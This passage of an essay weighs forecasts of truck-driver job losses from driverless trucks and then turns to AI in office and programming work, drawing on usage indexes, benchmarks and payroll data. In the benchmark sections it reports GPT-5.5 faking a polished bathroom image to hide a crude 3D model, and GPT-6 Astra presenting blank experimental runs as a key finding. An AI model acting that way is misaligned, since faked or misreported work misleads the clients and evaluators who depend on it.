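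Groshen and colleagues estimated that the third phase would eliminate 60 percent of the 1.53 million heavy-truck driving jobs if adoption was slow and 65 percent if it was fast, a loss of 919,000 to 996,000 jobs. This phase begins in the 2040s on the slow path and is nearly complete by 2050 on the fast one. Groshen and colleagues based the percentages on what experts at the group that commissioned the study expected, and call these figures "admittedly speculative".

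They attributed only a tenth of those losses, or 92,000 to 100,000 jobs, to the second phase. That is about a third of Viscelli's estimate for a broadly similar stage. Some of the difference comes from timing, since their second phase covers only a restricted set of routes, while Viscelli's estimate is for complete adoption.

They also estimated layoffs separately from lost jobs. Because about 10.5 percent of heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year anyway, eliminating 10,000 jobs in a year would mean laying off 8,950 people, by their estimate. At that ratio, the 996,000 jobs lost in the fast scenario would mean about 891,000 layoffs.

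| Forecast | What it counts | At risk | Where the trucks can go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | The whole occupation | 79 percent probability | No limit, since computers do every task |
| Groshen and colleagues, third phase | A share of heavy-truck jobs | 919,000 to 996,000 jobs | Nearly all routes |
| Gittleman and Monaco | Drivers on hauls over 200 miles | About 450,000 drivers | Long highway hauls |
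| Viscelli | Drivers at large carriers in four segments | 294,000 drivers | Highways and terminals near exits |
| Michigan and Carnegie Mellon | Hours on trips over 150 miles | 30,000 to over 500,000 drivers | Highways, in some or all states and seasons |
| Groshen and colleagues, second phase | A tenth of the third-phase losses | 92,000 to 100,000 jobs | Some routes |

If driverless trucks went door-to-door instead of driving only on the highway, the forecast share of long-haul hours at risk would rise only from 94 percent to 100, by a rough estimate, because most of those hours are already on the highway.

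Forecasters left out short trips because hubs aren't profitable on them, but a truck that needs no hub can run those trips too. Aurora's planned sand route for Detmar is 60 miles, which falls outside every definition of long-haul trucking. The count should therefore include drivers left out of the highway forecasts. If Groshen and colleagues' 60 to 65 percent applies to all of the roughly two million people who drive heavy trucks, between 1.2 and 1.3 million jobs are at risk. With their own smaller starting count, the figure is just under a million. Both figures are at least three times Viscelli's 294,000.

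The increase would be smaller at first. In Viscelli's facility-to-facility scenario, driverless trucks go only to big sites close to the interstate. He gave no total but thought this scenario would eliminate far more jobs than any of his others. It would put at risk drivers in private fleets that run regular routes between such sites, and some of the 75,000 drivers who haul containers from ports. Adding all the port drivers to his 294,000 gives 369,000, before counting private fleets. Most of the 100,000 or more local jobs he expected at truck ports would never be created.

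The third-phase percentages are guesses, so the estimate of about a million jobs is a guess too. It would be too high if many heavy-truck drivers handle specialized freight that needs a person on board, and too low if warehouses take over the non-driving work faster than the experts expected. But even if the percentages are far off, door-to-door automation would still put many more jobs at risk than highway automation, because most heavy-truck drivers don't work on long hauls.

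### A few dozen trucks

More recent estimates of the number of long-haul drivers are similar to the older ones. Torc's *Potential Workforce Impacts of Autonomous Trucks* (2025) gives about 400,000 long-haul drivers out of 3.3 million truck drivers and 7.6 million industry-related jobs. Torc, which develops self-driving trucks, uses these numbers to argue that automation will "augment and improve, not replace" the workforce. It also says that more than 240,000 driving jobs will become available each year through 2033.

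Those openings are less reassuring than they sound. If about 10.5 percent of two million heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation every year, carriers have to fill some 210,000 jobs a year to keep the same number of drivers. Most of Torc's openings would be of this kind, and a carrier that buys driverless trucks can leave those jobs unfilled. Torc also wants its trucks to run door-to-door, so they could replace other drivers besides the 400,000 in long-haul.

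The driverless fleet in 2026 is tiny next to any of these numbers, at a few dozen trucks, most of them hauling sand. The fastest timetable Viscelli thought realistic in 2018 had several thousand driverless trucks running between hubs by some point between 2025 and 2028, with the first trials of facility-to-facility driving in the same years. The number of trucks is far behind that schedule, but the move off the highway isn't, since Aurora expected to earn most of its 2026 revenue on runs between customers' own sites.

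Today's small fleet is a poor guide to how many jobs are eventually at risk. Aurora hopes to have about 200 driverless trucks by the end of the year. If each covers twice the distance that a lone driver can, they would do the work of 400 drivers, or 0.1% of Torc's 400,000. Replacing all 400,000 would take 200,000 trucks. Building that many would take 200 years at 1,000 trucks a year, the rate Aurora's contractor was due to reach in October, but less than eight years if output doubled every year from there.

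### Forecasts about other kinds of AI

Frey and Osborne tried to look past the technology of their day. They identified three kinds of work they thought computers were unlikely to master within a decade or two: handling irregular objects in cluttered places, creative work, and work that needs social intelligence. They expected computers to spread through nearly all other work. They wrote that how quickly engineers overcame these three bottlenecks would determine how far automation went.

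Automation reached creative work sooner than Frey and Osborne expected. They gave graphic designers a 0.08 probability of automation, about a tenth of the 0.79 they gave truckers. Less than ten years later, anyone could buy access to a program that drew pictures from a written description, while the companies building driverless trucks were still putting safety drivers in the cab. Graphic designers still have jobs, and 0.08 could yet prove right for the occupation as a whole. But Frey and Osborne based it on the assumption that originality would protect designers, which has held up poorly.

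Forecasts about office work often start from a list of the tasks AI can do now and count the people who do them. Gittleman and Monaco used the same method for trucks, with miles in place of tasks. It can give a good estimate of who is exposed if AI stays as it is. But reporting that estimate as the number of jobs AI will affect assumes that the list won't get longer, usually without evidence.

The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers handled this better than most, because their four scenarios show how much each extension of the trucks' range adds to the number of jobs at risk. A reader who doubts that driverless trucks will cope with snow can use the estimate from the second scenario. None of the scenarios, though, has the trucks driving past the highway exit to the warehouse door. Groshen and colleagues did include that step, and it raised their estimate of lost jobs tenfold. The size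 of that increase is guesswork, but anyone with a better estimate of what trucks can do on city streets can use it instead.

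## Where displaced drivers would go, and on what pay

Drivers who lose highway jobs may be able to stay in trucking. Developers have argued since 2018 that driverless trucks will create more driving work than they eliminate. Cheaper highway trips would lead customers to ship more freight, and drivers would still have to take each extra load to and from the hubs.

Uber's 2018 model expected trucking to add 766,000 jobs in ten years even without self-driving trucks, and more with them, according to FreightWaves' *Now that Uber Freight has launched, what does this mean for truckers?*. In all nine of its scenarios, work shifted from long hauls to local ones, according to Overdrive's *Uber, who’s invested big in autonomous truck tech, says driver jobs will shift, not disappear*. Aurora's Lia Theodosiou-Pisanelli makes a similar argument in *What do self-driving vehicles mean for jobs and the economy*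 and adds that many drivers prefer shorter routes.

Uber's baseline looks too high. The number of heavy-truck drivers has grown from about 1.7 million in 2016 to about two million, well short of the baseline's pace, though Uber may have counted other drivers too. The important claim, about extra freight, doesn't depend on the baseline.

### How much local work extra freight would bring

The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers split every 100 hours of long-haul work into 94 on the highway (including required rest) and 6 on local streets. If driverless trucks take over the highway, drivers keep 6 hours. If freight then grows by half, they have 9, which is still 91 percent fewer than before. Freight would have to reach nearly 17 times today's level for local driving to make up for the lost highway hours.

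The researchers put the loss at 89 percent for the same growth. Their article doesn't show the calculation, but the loss would be 89 percent if the extra freight moved on shorter trips, with a tenth of the hours on streets. The 50 extra hours would then include 5 local hours instead of 3. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

They thought growth of 50 percent was unlikely because trucks already carry about 70 percent of the country's freight by weight. Moving all the remaining freight by truck would add only about 43 percent, and much of it goes by rail for reasons other than cost or speed, such as its weight or a factory's location beside the tracks. Most of the growth would therefore have to come from new shipments.

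The number of new shipments depends on how far prices fall. The researchers matched growth of 50 percent to an elasticity of 5, meaning that freight grows by 5 percent for every 1 percent fall in price. This implies that prices fall by only 10 percent. The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign's *Self-driving trucks will redraw US economic map* reports an estimate by economists there that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35 percent. If prices fell by that much, an elasticity of about 1.4 would be enough for 50 percent growth, which is not implausible.

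A better objection is that the 6 hours leave out everything drivers do while parked. The table repeats the calculation with two other ways of counting, using the previous section's trip of 15 hours on highways and 2 on streets.

| What counts as the driver's hours | Hours left out of 100 | After freight grows by half | Freight needed to get back to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving and required rest | 6 | 9 | Nearly 17 times today's |
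| Driving only | 12 | 18 | 8.5 times |
| All work, if half of it isn't driving | 56 | 84 | 1.8 times |

Uber's claim no longer looks absurd in the last row, but even there freight would have to grow by about 80 percent. That row is the best case for drivers, since it gives them all the work that isn't highway driving, and yard staff would probably fuel and inspect the driverless trucks. Those yard jobs would be new, but highway truck stops, which employ about 70,000 people, would lose customers. The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers thought the jobs gained and lost might roughly cancel out.

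### The drivers who leave anyway

Carriers can also cut driver jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who quit or retire. In *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Driving Systems in Long-Haul Trucking*, a study for the US Department of Transportation, Waschik, Taylor and colleagues (2021) estimated that the country had about 528,000 long-haul drivers and assumed that 10.5 percent of them, or about 55,000, leave the occupation each year. At that rate, if carriers need 40,000 fewer drivers next year, they can hire 15,000 instead of 55,000 and lay off nobody.

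In symbols, if carriers employ E₀ drivers this year and need E₁ next year, the number they have to hire is

H = E₁ − E₀ + 0.105 × E₀

A negative H means layoffs, and it happens when the number of jobs falls by more than 10.5 percent in a year.

How quickly jobs disappear depends on how quickly carriers buy driverless trucks. Waschik and colleagues modeled fast, medium and slow adoption, in which driverless trucks make up 75, 48 and 19 percent of new purchases ten years after the technology goes on sale. Long-haul tractors last about nine years, so even in the fast scenario only a fraction of the fleet is replaced each year. In the model, nearly a fifth of long-haul freight, such as hazardous loads, still has a human on board.

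Carriers keep hiring drivers in the slow and medium scenarios. In the fast scenario, layoffs last five years and peak at about 11,000 in the eleventh year, or 1.7 percent of the drivers carriers would otherwise have employed.

Layoffs come that late because fewer drivers leave each year as the workforce shrinks. Suppose there is work for 650,000 drivers and driverless trucks already do half of it. About 34,000 of the remaining 325,000 drivers leave in a year. If driverless trucks take over another 8 percent of the total work that year, 52,000 jobs go. Departures and the roughly 6,000 jobs added by freight growth absorb about 40,000 of those losses, and carriers have to lay off the other 12,000 drivers.

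Waschik and colleagues concluded that layoffs "should not be a significant concern", partly because short-haul carriers replace about 134,000 drivers a year. Meera Joshi, then acting head of the federal truck-safety agency, had just warned of "extremely real and broad impacts" on the workforce, according to FreightWaves' *DOT study predicts no mass layoffs from driverless trucks*. In the same article, Finch Fulton, a former Transportation Department official who had joined the startup Locomation (which closed two years later), predicted that today's truckers would probably be able to retire as truckers.

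Groshen and colleagues used the same 10.5 percent but estimated that nearly nine in ten lost jobs lead to a layoff. In the Transportation Department model, losing 10,000 jobs in a year leads to no layoffs. The results differ because Groshen and colleagues counted only departures among the drivers whose jobs disappear, while Waschik and colleagues let a retirement anywhere in the country make room for a driver displaced anywhere else. The second assumption is fairly reasonable for a move from one long-haul job to another, because a driver who spends weeks on the road can work for a carrier in another state. It is much less reasonable for a move to local work, which requires living near the freight.

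The model also assumes that automation doesn't affect self-employed owner-operators, who made up 35 percent of experienced long-haul drivers in a 2010 survey that Viscelli used. Automation can reduce their income without layoffs if their loads stop coming or pay less. But the model also ignores any growth in local driving, which would soften the losses. Slides in the U.S. Department of Transportation's *Macroeconomic Impacts of Automated Long-Haul Trucking* (2025) repeat that caveat and warn that the study's picture of the industry is five or six years old.

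### Why turnover of 95 percent doesn't help much

A driver who quits one carrier for another leaves one opening and fills another, so the number of jobs available to displaced drivers doesn't change. High turnover at trucking companies is therefore not evidence that automation would be painless, though people often cite it that way. Turnover at large truckload carriers was running at 95 percent a year in late 2017, according to Viscelli, but that figure counts departures from a company, whereas the 10.5 percent counts departures from the occupation.

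High turnover makes job losses harder to see. A truckload carrier that buys driverless trucks can become much smaller within months just by not hiring, without any layoffs. The losses fall on drivers who quit expecting to find work at another carrier, as they always had, and on trainees whom nobody hires.

Less-than-truckload carriers have the reverse problem. Their turnover was 7 percent, so a carrier relying on departures alone would need almost ten years to halve its number of highway drivers. Highway-only trucks also make the most sense for these carriers, since they already change drivers at their terminals. But Viscelli noted that their drivers are older and tend to retire early, and that many belong to a union that could bargain over the change.

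### How fast is fast?

In the accelerated scenario of a forecast Aurora commissioned from the consultancy Steer, 170,000 driverless trucks cover 33 billion miles a year by 2035, according to FreightWaves' *Self-driving trucks could deliver $9 billion in annual consumer savings, report finds*. That is about 194,000 miles per truck. If a human driver covers 100,000 miles a year, the same mileage would take 330,000 drivers.

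If the trucks arrived at an even pace from 2027, they would take the work of about 37,000 drivers a year, fewer than the 55,000 who leave each year. But Aurora hopes to have only about 200 driverless trucks at the end of 2026. To reach 170,000 by steady growth, the fleet would have to more than double every year, and more than half of the trucks would arrive in the last year. Those trucks alone would do the work of about 175,000 drivers, three times as many as normally leave in a year. Growth in freight would offset some of the lost work. Still, the forecast Aurora paid for is compatible with either no net layoffs or very large ones, depending on how the trucks' arrival is spread over the years.

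The Steer report emphasizes other jobs. It says the driverless truck industry already supports 17,000 of them, and that 82 percent of workers on autonomous vehicles earn more than the national median wage. With so few driverless trucks on the road, most of those jobs presumably involve developing the trucks, and a 50-year-old driver can learn little about his own prospects from the wage figure. Alongside the report, Aurora promised $1 million for training, or about $3 for each of the 330,000 drivers. Viscelli has proposed a tax on driverless miles to pay for drivers' transitions. At one cent a mile, it would raise $330 million a year from the trucks in Steer's forecast.

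### Good jobs and bad ones

Viscelli agrees with the developers about more than one might expect. He thinks there will probably be enough driving jobs for everyone whom the highway trucks displace, partly because online shopping needs so many delivery drivers. His worry is that most of the new jobs will be bad. These are the average annual earnings he gave in 2018, from surveys between 2014 and 2017:

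| Kind of driving | Average pay |
|---|---|
| Less-than-truckload, highway | $69,000 |
| Parcel, highway | $60,000 |
| Truckload | $47,000 to $54,000 |
| Local delivery in light trucks | $36,000 |
| Port, employees | $35,000 |
| Port, independent contractors | $29,000 |

He expected hub work to look like port work, since both involve hauling trailers short distances between customers and a yard. Local trucks don't need to be very reliable, so anyone with an old tractor can compete. More than 80 percent of port drivers were contractors, and he thought most of them should legally have been employees. Port drivers worked 59 hours a week on average, which works out to less than $10 an hour for contractors.

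Displaced long-haul drivers who moved to local work at the hubs would earn much less per hour if carriers paid them by the mile. At 60 cents a mile, a long-haul driver who covers 500 miles in an 11-hour day earns $300, or about $27 an hour. A local driver who spends most of the same 11 hours at docks and gates, and covers 120 miles, earns $72, or about $6.50 an hour. Carriers could not recruit many people at that rate, so they would need to pay hub drivers by the hour or the load. Drivers paid by the load would still earn less per hour whenever they were delayed.

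Drivers could still wait unpaid at hubs, even though a hub operator, unlike a port, has an expensive driverless truck standing in the yard and a strong reason to keep freight moving. The cheapest way to make sure the truck never waits is to have a few spare drivers waiting for it, which costs the operator nothing if the drivers are contractors. Whether they are paid for that time therefore depends largely on the law. *Will Robotic Trucks Be “Sweatshops on Wheels”?*, a later essay by Viscelli in Issues in Science and Technology, identifies two of the legal questions as whether truckers must get the minimum wage for time when they aren't driving, and how much independence makes someone a contractor.

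Some local work pays fairly well. Less-than-truckload carriers paid their own local drivers only about $9,600, or 14 percent, less than their highway drivers. A highway driver who moved to a local route at such a company would do far better than one who bought a used tractor and queued at a hub.

### Who wants the local jobs, and where they are

The Michigan and Carnegie Mellon researchers interviewed five truck drivers, and nearly all who discussed shorter trips at lower pay found them unattractive. One was reluctant because he would have to live near a city. The hubs would be on the edges of cities, and around 40 percent of older truckers come from rural areas.

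Five drivers is a small sample, and all five stayed in long-haul trucking, while most people who try it leave. About half of the drivers hired by one large truckload carrier had left within 28 weeks. More than 10 million Americans hold a commercial driver's license, but only about three million trucks require one. Many of the other license holders presumably quit because they wanted to sleep at home. Developers are probably right that local jobs would appeal to them, but displaced long-haul drivers would then have to compete with them for the work.

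The jobs may also be in different places from today's trucking jobs. The Illinois economists found that cheaper trucking would increase exports to other states most, in percentage terms, from states such as Mississippi, Kentucky, Arkansas, Kansas and Iowa. Taejun Mo, the paper's first author, said that a major transportation hub today might not be one in the future, and that drivers and mechanics risked losing their jobs unless they learned new skills. The paper models trade, so it doesn't include estimates of how many drivers each state would need.

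Some of the new work could be done remotely. D'Agostino and Fuller, who expect remote supervision to last, argue that regulation will shape how good those jobs are. The number of jobs depends on how many trucks one person can watch. A truck that runs 20 hours a day needs 140 hours of supervision a week. If one person can watch ten trucks, each truck takes 14 hours of that person's time a week, about a third of a full-time job, and does the work of two drivers. That is roughly one remote job for every six driving jobs, and the remote jobs might not be in the United States. Waymo told a Senate committee in February 2026 that workers in the Philippines were giving guidance to its cars on American streets.

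### If the trucks go to the door

The Teamsters union, which represents many American truckers, raised the Waymo case in testimony to a Senate subcommittee that June. In *Testimony of Cole Scandaglia* (2026), the union's deputy political director called it "not a credible claim" that employers would automate only small parts of the industry, when their main reason for buying the trucks was to get rid of labor costs. According to Land Line's *Driverless trucks may take the wheel, but what about the jobs?* (2026), he conceded in the hearing that hundreds of thousands of people would not lose their jobs next week.

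Chris Spear, who heads the American Trucking Associations, the carriers' main trade group, answered that automation would mean "an evolution—not an elimination" of the job. In *Statement of Chris Spear* (2026), he pointed to livestock, liquids, hazardous materials and oversize loads as freight that will need drivers. That is a fair point about those loads, but it doesn't help someone who hauls ordinary boxes between warehouses.

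Scandaglia has the stronger argument, because companies have already begun to automate local driving. The startup Gatik ran trucks with nobody aboard on a 7.4-mile route for Walmart in Bentonville, Arkansas, in 2021, according to the Transportation Department's slides. In the week of the Senate hearing, PepsiCo announced a deal to use Gatik's trucks in its North American supply chain. These short, regular trips are the kind of work that displaced highway drivers are supposed to move into.

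Uber's promise depended on door-to-door driverless trucks being a very long time away. When a driverless truck carries a load from door to door, there are no hubs and so no hub drivers, and extra freight creates no local driving. In the 100-hour example, drivers would have no driving hours left, even if freight grew by 50 percent.

Drivers leaving the occupation would still limit layoffs, but how much depends even more on how quickly jobs are lost. In Groshen and colleagues' forecast for trucks that can go nearly everywhere, just under a million of 1.53 million heavy-truck jobs disappear. About 160,000 heavy-truck drivers leave the occupation each year at first. If the jobs were lost evenly over 25 years, departures would cover the losses throughout. Over ten years, layoffs would begin in the seventh year, and over five years they would begin immediately. The 134,000 short-haul openings that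 reassured Waschik and colleagues would be disappearing at the same time.

The hubs could also open and then close. McKinsey expects driverless trucks to start bypassing them as early as 2027 and to keep doing so until 2040. A long-haul driver who moves to the edge of Dallas in 2029 and borrows to buy a tractor for hub work could lose that job to the same trucks before paying off the loan.

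## Whether AI in office and software work follows the same order

Truck developers chose where to start and then had to build machines for it. Companies such as Anthropic, which makes Claude, and OpenAI, which makes GPT, released general-purpose AI models that could attempt almost any computer work, and customers decided which tasks to give them. Usage records show which tasks customers handed over first. Tests on complete pieces of work show how close AI is to doing whole jobs, and payroll data show whether employers need fewer people.

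### What people hand to Claude

Anthropic publishes the most detailed records of AI use in a series of reports called the Anthropic Economic Index. The company samples conversations with Claude and matches each to a task in the Labor Department's database of what people in each occupation do. The index covers only Anthropic's customers, who may not be typical AI users.

Programming came first and is still the largest use. In February 2026 it made up 35 percent of use in a sample of one million conversations, according to The Decoder. Use was also becoming less concentrated on Claude's chat site, where the ten most common tasks accounted for 19 percent of traffic, down from 24 percent three months earlier.

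In the January report, people were using Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49 percent of occupations (*Anthropic Economic Index Reveals How AI Reshapes Work*, 2026). A task counts once it appears in enough conversations, even if most people in the occupation still do it themselves, so the figure can overstate how much work is automated. Anthropic also adjusted for how often Claude succeeded and how much each task mattered to the job. After that adjustment, Claude was still proficient in large parts of some jobs, including data entry clerk and database architect.

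Users rate AI's abilities higher. Enterprise DNA (2026) reports that in a survey of about 9,700 Claude users for the June report, roughly half said AI could already handle at least half of their work tasks, and 35 percent expected it to handle most or nearly all of them within a year. The respondents had already chosen to use Claude, and many work in computing. *A New Report Reveals Why Robots Aren’t Taking Your Job Anytime Soon* (Potts, 2026) reports that researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis found that adoption across the wider workforce fell short of the industry's claims.

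Anthropic also sorts conversations by whether the user hands over the task (automation) or works through it with Claude (augmentation). On the chat site the two are close, with augmentation at 52 percent and automation at 45 percent in the January report. Among companies that build Claude into their own software, Anthropic classed 77 percent of use as automation in September 2025, compared with about half on the chat site.

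The gap makes sense if hand-offs matter. Someone using a chatbot pastes in the material, reads the answer and carries it to wherever it is needed, much like the local drivers at both ends of a driverless truck's trip. A company that connects the model to its own files has to build that connection only once, and handing over each additional invoice then takes little work.

The automation share has not risen in every period, as it should if AI were steadily moving from helping workers to replacing them. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation rose slightly between November 2025 and February 2026, both on the chat site and in business use. But coding was moving from the chat site to the business channel, where a growing share came from Claude Code, a tool that edits files and runs programs itself. Usage records therefore clearly show that AI entered jobs task by task, but it is much less clear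 from them whether people are giving it longer stretches of work.

### Tests on complete pieces of work

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete a whole commission to a standard a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, which supplies AI training data, built it from real freelance projects. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, the benchmark contains 240 projects in 23 fields, representing more than 6,000 hours of work worth more than $140,000. One brief asks for a 3D model of an engagement ring with a different stone, and another for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company. Human judges compare each AI deliverable with the one a paid professional made. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they rate the AI's work at least as good.

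When the index came out in October 2025, the best AI agent completed 2.5 percent of the projects, or six. By July 2026 Anthropic's Fable 5 had reached 15.8 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026) notes that in November Anthropic reported 41.3 percent, or about 99 projects, for Fable 5's successor, Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent each for Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

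A client who could try the AI first, and pay a professional only when it failed, would care about the cost of trying as well as the pass rate. The average project is worth about $583 and took a professional 25 hours. The Center for AI Safety capped spending at $50 a project for most models and $150 for Fable 5. If p is the pass rate, trying the AI first saves an average of p × $583, minus the cost of the attempt. The client comes out ahead only if that is more than the cost of checking the work.

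| Model | Pass rate | Professional fees saved | Cap on AI spending | Left to pay for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | $37 | $50 | –$13 |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | $48 | $50 | –$2 |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% | $92 | $150 | –$58 |
| Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | $241 | $150 (assumed) | $91 |

Most attempts stopped short of the cap, so the real costs are lower, and the three older models may have saved a little money on some projects. But checking also costs money, and at the professionals' average rate of about $23 an hour, $91 pays for just under four hours of it per project. Fable 5.2 is the first model for which trying the AI first looks clearly worthwhile, though a client with a complicated brief could still spend the whole saving on checking. The break-even rule for transfer hubs applies here too, with the cost of trying and checking in place of the cost of the two yards.

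Clients can't yet hand the checking to a machine either. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge that opened both deliverables in the proper software and decided whether a client would accept the AI's work. Its developers tuned it until it matched the human judges on older models, but it scored newer models far too high, giving GPT-5.5 17.9 percent where the humans gave 6.3 percent. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of a bathroom, and a judge had to open the actual 3D model to see that it was crude and misshapen. The AI judge did rank the models in nearly the right order, so it is useful for comparing them but not for deciding whether any of them is good enough.

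The index also found that pass rates did not fall as projects took professionals longer, and if anything rose slightly, which doesn't fit the expectation that AI will start with short, simple work and move on to long, difficult work. AI could not transcribe music or playtest a real-time game, which a skilled person does quickly, but in minutes it finished some digital art and coding that would take a person hours. In Claude's usage records, by contrast, the January index report found that the success rate fell as tasks got longer, though it was only slightly lower for complex tasks (66 percent) than for simple ones (70 percent). Both results could be right, since people choose what to bring to a chatbot and presumably avoid what they know it can't do.

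Freelance projects come with a brief and all the files, unlike most office work. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) reviews the index and two other tests, including GDPval, OpenAI's set of tasks from a range of occupations. In 2025, AI systems already matched or beat professionals on GDPval nearly half the time. Brand and Burnham argued that even high scores on such tests would not mean that AI could automate a profession, because the tasks are well defined and mostly self-contained.

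AI models score lower on tests that include the disorganized material of real work. Artificial Analysis, a firm that compares AI models, used thousands of chat messages, emails, meeting transcripts and data files to build projects meant to take several weeks. The best model, Fable 5, met every requirement on only 3 percent of the 91 tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*. No model met even half of the requirements on 31 of the tasks.

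Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested models on its own staff's work. In the first round, six models attempted 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the output against the requirements they would set for a colleague, and the two best models met 65 percent of them. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye 2026) called this a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece if an employee had submitted it.

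The models did well on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis, and badly on work that required judgment. When GPT-6 Astra was asked to run a small experiment on other AI models, it set the limit on their answers so low that 22 percent of runs returned nothing. It then reported the blank results as a key finding about what those models could do. A person who had made that mistake would probably have looked at a few of the blank results before reporting them.

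A second round in November included Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reported that again none met the employee standard, including the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI ability.

The best two models scored 65 percent in the first round, but a model can get that score without finishing a single task, because a report with one serious mistake still needs a person to find and fix it. Kremer's O-ring formula multiplies the quality of the steps for this reason. The remaining 35 percent may also be the hardest part, if the models earned the easier points first.

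Epoch dropped a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch's staff now partly automate that work. This fits the easiest-first view, which expects AI to take over a job's tasks one at a time while the job remains. The test covers one small employer whose staff write about AI, so it is more a close look at a few jobs than a sample of office work.

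### Young workers on the payroll

If AI has taken over tasks but not jobs, employment could still fall, because a firm can divide the remaining work among fewer people. The best evidence on this comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million workers month by month from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranks occupations by how much of their work a language model could help with, and divides them into fifths.

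They found no sign of widespread job losses. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, total employment in the sample grew by about 6 percent, and employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4 percent. But among people aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11 percent in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed jobs was therefore 19 percent below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89/1.10 = 0.81). By the same measure, the gap was 15 percent in July 2025. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

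Firms reduced the number of young workers in exposed jobs mostly by hiring less. These workers did not leave or lose their jobs more often than others. But workers age out of the 22-to-25 group, so it shrinks unless employers keep hiring. If a firm hires 25 people a year at age 22 and keeps them all, it has 100 workers aged 22 to 25. If it cuts hiring to 20 a year, it has 80 of them four years later without having dismissed anyone. Long-haul carriers could also reduce their number of drivers by leaving openings unfilled, and the loss would again fall on people looking for work.

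The losses were concentrated in occupations where people use Claude mainly to hand over tasks. In occupations where people mostly work alongside it, employment held steady or grew, especially among older workers. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI substitutes best for the codified knowledge in textbooks and written procedures, which is mostly what new graduates have, and that people keep an advantage in what they learn by doing the job.

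It is less clear whether AI caused the gap. Critics pointed out that interest rates rose sharply in 2022, which could have slowed hiring in the same occupations, and asked whether the decline came too early for AI to explain it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues responded to both points in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), and the August revision has more data on them. The table shows how much less employment of 22-to-25-year-olds grew in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI than in the least exposed fifth, after adjusting for different rival explanations. The last column gives the 95 percent range calculated from the reported standard errors.

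| Allowing for | Difference in growth, percentage points | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | –18 | –25 to –11 |
| Interest rates | –18 | –26 to –10 |
| Work from home | –15 | –24 to –6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | –9 | –19 to +1 |
| All three | –8 | –19 to +3 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap. Education explains about half, and the rest is compatible with AI having no effect. But most jobs involving codified knowledge also require a degree, so comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates may remove part of AI's effect along with education's, and the payroll data can't separate the two.

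*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), by the same researchers, lists other weaknesses in the paper. The exposed and unexposed occupations were already on somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly during the pandemic. The gap is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys, and estimates that allow for each firm's overall hiring have become more sensitive to how the researchers set them up. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and Census Bureau data show a broadly similar pattern. AI is probably responsible for some of the missing entry-level jobs, but 19 percent is better read as an upper estimate of its share than as a measurement.

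### Programming as a bundle of tasks

Programmers were among the first office workers to use AI heavily, so their work shows the order most clearly. A programmer finds out what a customer or colleague needs, decides how to build it, writes the code, tests it, has someone review it, releases it and fixes it when it breaks.

In software, AI started by writing small pieces of code. In 2021 GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, introduced Copilot, which suggested the next few lines as the programmer typed. Later tools took on larger changes. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite a rise in AI's score on software engineering benchmarks from 4.4 percent in 2023 to 71.7 percent in 2024. By September 2026 the writers at Latent Space, a newsletter for AI engineers, had tried GPT-6 Astra on every practical problem they could think of and put it among the first "fully capable AI Engineers".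 Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, ranked its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, first on their own set of 206 expert tasks but called it bad at software engineering.

Programming isn't easy, so difficulty doesn't obviously explain why AI would automate it early. But programs are unusually easy to check. A computer can run a program and its tests in minutes, and AI developers can use those tests to train the next model. As on the interstate, the consequences of a failure matter more than the complexity of the work. Most software failures happen on a test machine, where they do almost no damage and nobody gets hurt.

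People still do this work, though they spend their hours differently. METR, a nonprofit that measures AI abilities, ran a pilot in which it randomly gave programmers either Fable 5 or Anthropic's older Opus 4.6 and asked them to make a script run faster. Each had eight hours of active working time. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) reports that people using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the Opus group did in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot compares two generations of AI on a single task with an easily timed result, so it probably overstates AI's benefit in ordinary programming. The gain from changing models is still large.

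The hand-offs in programming come at the two ends, as they do in a hub network. Somebody describes the change to the AI, and somebody reviews what comes back. Suppose the description takes 10 minutes, the review takes a quarter as long as writing the code by hand would have, and a person writes the code by hand whenever the review fails. If writing takes t minutes and the AI succeeds with probability p, using it saves time when

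t × (p – 0.25) > 10

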